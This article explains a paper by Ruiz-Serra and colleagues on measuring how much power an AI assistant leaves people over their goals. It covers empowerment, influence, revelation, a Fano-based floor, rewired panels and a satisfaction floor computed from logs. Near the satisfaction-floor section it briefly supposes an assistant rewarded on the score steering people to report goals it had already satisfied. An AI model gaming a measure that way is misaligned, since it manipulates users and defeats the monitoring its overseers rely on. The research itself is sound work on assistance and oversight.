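The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s about guessing. Imagine an observer who sees which lamp lights and guesses that the person wanted that one. If the person usually gets what they want, the observer is usually right. But nobody can guess well from evidence that carries little information. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, a small chance of error requires the evidence to remove almost all of the initial uncertainty. People who reach their goals therefore reveal them. If $I$ is individual power, the observer's error rate is at most $e=1-2^{I}/N$, and

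$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If $e$ is above $(N-1)/N$, which is the error rate of a blind guess, the floor is zero. The argument requires that no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once, since the observer couldn't otherwise tell which of them the person was after.

The next inequality holds because a person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so what happens can't contain more information about the goal than those actions put there. Influence here has to mean directed information, because ordinary mutual information would also count the person's reactions to events, such as those of the person who copied a flashing lamp.

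Empowerment comes last because it is the maximum influence a person could have under any way of choosing actions. Their real behaviour is one of those ways, so the influence it gives them can't exceed their empowerment.

According to the paper, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. The proofs of the chain are short and rely on standard results, so they are fairly easy to check.

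### Influence over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Suppose a panel has a dial with 1,024 settings that are irrelevant to every goal the person might have, and the four buttons that would serve their goals don't work. Empowerment is $\log_2 1024=10$ bits, but revelation is zero because pressing the button for their goal does nothing. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose this panel over one with no dial and four working buttons, which has only 2 bits of empowerment but serves all four goals.

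The person could use the dial to signal which goal they had. That would raise revelation to at most 2 bits, and they would still not reach the goal unless someone responded to the signal.

The problem gets worse as the assistant looks further ahead. In the earlier example of seven switches and four paths, the switches gave the person 9 bits over three steps and the paths gave about 3.7. Over ten steps, the formulas that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive give 30 bits for the switches and 5.4 for the paths. The gap grows without limit because a person can flip another switch at every step but needs to reach their goal only once.

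Measuring real behaviour would avoid this mistake as long as the person kept trying the dead buttons, because their influence would then be zero. But real influence doesn't guarantee that a person's actions reveal their goal either. Someone who presses one of four working buttons at random, regardless of what they want, exerts 2 bits of influence but reveals nothing about their goal and gets what they want only a quarter of the time.

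### The rewired panel

Now suppose someone secretly rewires the four working buttons so that each lights a lamp the person expects from a different button. The person presses the same buttons as before. Revelation stays at 2 bits, because an observer who knows the wiring can still work out the goal from the lamp. But the person never gets the lamp they want, so the floor falls from 2 bits to zero.

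There are 24 ways to connect four buttons to four lamps, and all of them give 2 bits of revelation, real influence and empowerment. Only one serves all four goals, and nine serve none. These measures don't reflect whether the panel is wired wrongly, just as capacity doesn't reflect whether a person always presses the wrong button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example with two goals and an interface that fails 10% of the time. Revelation is 0.9 bits with either wiring, but the success rate is 90% with the right wiring and zero with the wrong one.

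This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links influence to reward, because that theorem doesn't cover people who misjudge the controls.

### Whether the person relearns the panel

Expecting the person to keep pressing the same buttons after the wiring changes is itself an assumption about behaviour. A person who sees the wrong lamp light up will probably try another button, and could soon know the new wiring as well as they knew the old. The assumption is more realistic if the person can't see the result or sees it only weeks later.

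Habit can also cause mistakes when people know about a change. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 28 people for six days to answer four pictures with one of two responses. They then told participants that the correct responses to two of the pictures had changed and let them practise. With only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, participants answered correctly on 63.6% of trials with the changed pictures and 88.8% with the others. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response to the changed pictures about 28 percentage points less often. A model that assumes people never relearn would therefore be too pessimistic about someone who has time to think, while one that assumes perfect relearning would be too optimistic about someone in a hurry. The study doesn't show how quickly people would discover an unannounced change.

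Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, made an earlier version of the rewiring argument. They pointed out that scrambling the keys of a keyboard leaves the information from keypresses to characters unchanged. Their remedy was to add a second term to the score, which measures how much the situation on the screen tells one about the person's next command:

$$I(x;s')_{\text{total}}=I(s;x)+I(x;s'\mid s)$$

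Here $x$ is the command, $s$ the current state and $s'$ the next state. The remedy assumes that people give less consistent commands when an interface confuses them, which lowers the score of a scrambled keyboard. It doesn't help if someone calmly keeps pressing the old keys.

The researchers tested the score on recordings from four earlier studies, in which people typed or controlled simulated devices by keyboard or eye gaze. It predicted success in four of the five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. At first, the correlation was negative for one set of Lunar Lander games, because the copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's inputs. That reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead measured influence on the end of the game. They made this change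 after seeing the players' results, so the new correlation is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

In a further experiment, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose directions the software had rotated. The software searched for the rotation with the highest score and usually settled on either none or 180 degrees. A mouse rotated by 180 degrees always moves the cursor the opposite way, much like a rewired panel, yet people tended to find it easy to use. Across participants and rotations, the score and success had a rank correlation of 0.87. Information can therefore be a good guide to success when people adapt, but it doesn't guarantee success if they don't.

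Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are right that individual power detects a rewired panel without assuming that confused users become noisier, but the score it gives the panel depends on its model of their behaviour. Users lose only a few presses if the model predicts that they will relearn the panel, but all of them if it predicts that they will keep pressing as before.

### Goals that stay hidden

An observer may fail to discover someone's goal for two reasons. The person may behave the same way for different goals, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *aliasing*, or different behaviour may lead to outcomes that look alike, which they call *ambiguity*. If $Z$ stands for the way of behaving that a goal produces, the remaining uncertainty divides exactly:

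$$H(G\mid\xi)=\underbrace{H(G\mid Z)}_{\text{aliasing}}+\underbrace{H(Z\mid\xi)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Suppose a person has four possible goals but doesn't know about button four, so they press button three for the last two goals. That adds 0.5 bits of aliasing. If buttons one and two also light the same lamp, that adds 0.5 bits of ambiguity. Revelation is then 1 bit instead of 2. Teaching the person about button four would remove the aliasing, and repairing the wiring would remove the ambiguity.

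However, the division doesn't separate the person's faults from the panel's. A person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time still behaves differently for each goal, so their slips count as ambiguity, just as faulty wiring does.

### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power depends on how someone would act with goals they may not have, which nobody can read from a log. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two figures that a log can supply. One is the share of interactions in which people reached the goal they were pursuing, $\bar P$. The other is the average number of possible goals that an interaction satisfied, whether or not anyone wanted them, $\bar K$. The chance of satisfying a randomly chosen goal is $\bar K/N$, and the *satisfaction floor* compares the two rates:

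$$I(G;\xi)\ge \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

Suppose there are 16 possible goals, people reach theirs 80% of the time, and each interaction satisfies two goals on average. The floor on their influence is then 1.72 bits. If each interaction satisfied eight goals, the floor would fall to 0.28 bits, because people would often get what they wanted whatever they did.

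Goals can overlap in this version, so success doesn't always require influence. If an assistant satisfied all 16 goals every time, everyone would get what they wanted and the floor would be zero. The floor can also be positive when people don't get what they want. It would be 0.19 bits if an assistant always satisfied two goals but never the one the person was pursuing. Anyone using the floor as a monitor therefore has to check that people reach their goals more often than they would by chance.

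The satisfaction floor needs no behaviour model, since the log records what people really did. But the log must also record which goal each person was pursuing, so someone has to find that out, for example by asking. Individual power needs a behaviour model but no record of people's goals. The satisfaction floor also depends on which goals are on the list and how the designer divides the log into interactions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues haven't applied the formula to real logs. They recommend it only for monitoring, because rewarding an assistant for a high score would corrupt the measurement. For example, the assistant might steer people towards reporting goals that it had already satisfied.

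### How often the measures agree

The panels are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any of the outcomes can be the person's goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve it.

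On average, a state had 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits. The predicted order held in all 50,000 states, as it should if the proof and the code are correct. Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits. Revelation fell short of this mainly because unreliable actions created 1.69 bits of ambiguity, while aliasing accounted for only 0.14 bits.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Choosing one of 50 states at random would produce a match only 2% of the time, so both rates are well above chance, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. The state with the most revelation also ranked high for empowerment, at the 98th percentile on average.

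For an assistant meant to help people reach their goals, the more relevant comparison is between empowerment and the floor, which ranks these states in the same order as individual power does. Empowerment and the floor have a rank correlation of 0.58, which means they order roughly four in five pairs of states the same way. So empowerment was a reasonable but imperfect guide to individual power.

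Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours agreement. Every outcome is something the person might want, so there are no useless dials, and nobody has rewired anything. The simulated person also knows the probabilities and never makes mistakes. Agreement fell when there were more actions and outcomes, and real environments have far more of both.

### What capacity can rule out

When an assistant calculates individual power, it uses a model of the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the floor therefore applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose an assistant believes that the person at the five-button panel hits the right button 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The assistant computes a floor of 1.00 bits, while actual revelation is only 0.40 bits.

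Empowerment doesn't have this weakness. It is at least as high as the influence of any behaviour, so it remains a valid upper limit whether the person is careful, careless or confused. It still depends on the ability model, and an assistant that overlooked some of the person's actions could set the limit too low. If a person's possible goals are equally likely and exclude each other, the standard form of Fano's inequality that Scarlett and Cevher give turns empowerment into a limit on success:

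$$P(\text{success})\le\frac{\mathfrak{E}+1}{\log_2 N}$$

Suppose a jukebox holds 1,024 songs, a customer could want any of them, and the damaged controls provide 1 bit of empowerment. However skilled the customer is, the first song played will be the one they want at most 20% of the time. An assistant can therefore use empowerment to detect when people have too little influence to get what they want. If repairs raised empowerment to 10 bits, the formula would no longer rule out the customer getting the right song every time, but the added options might all control the volume rather than the choice of song.
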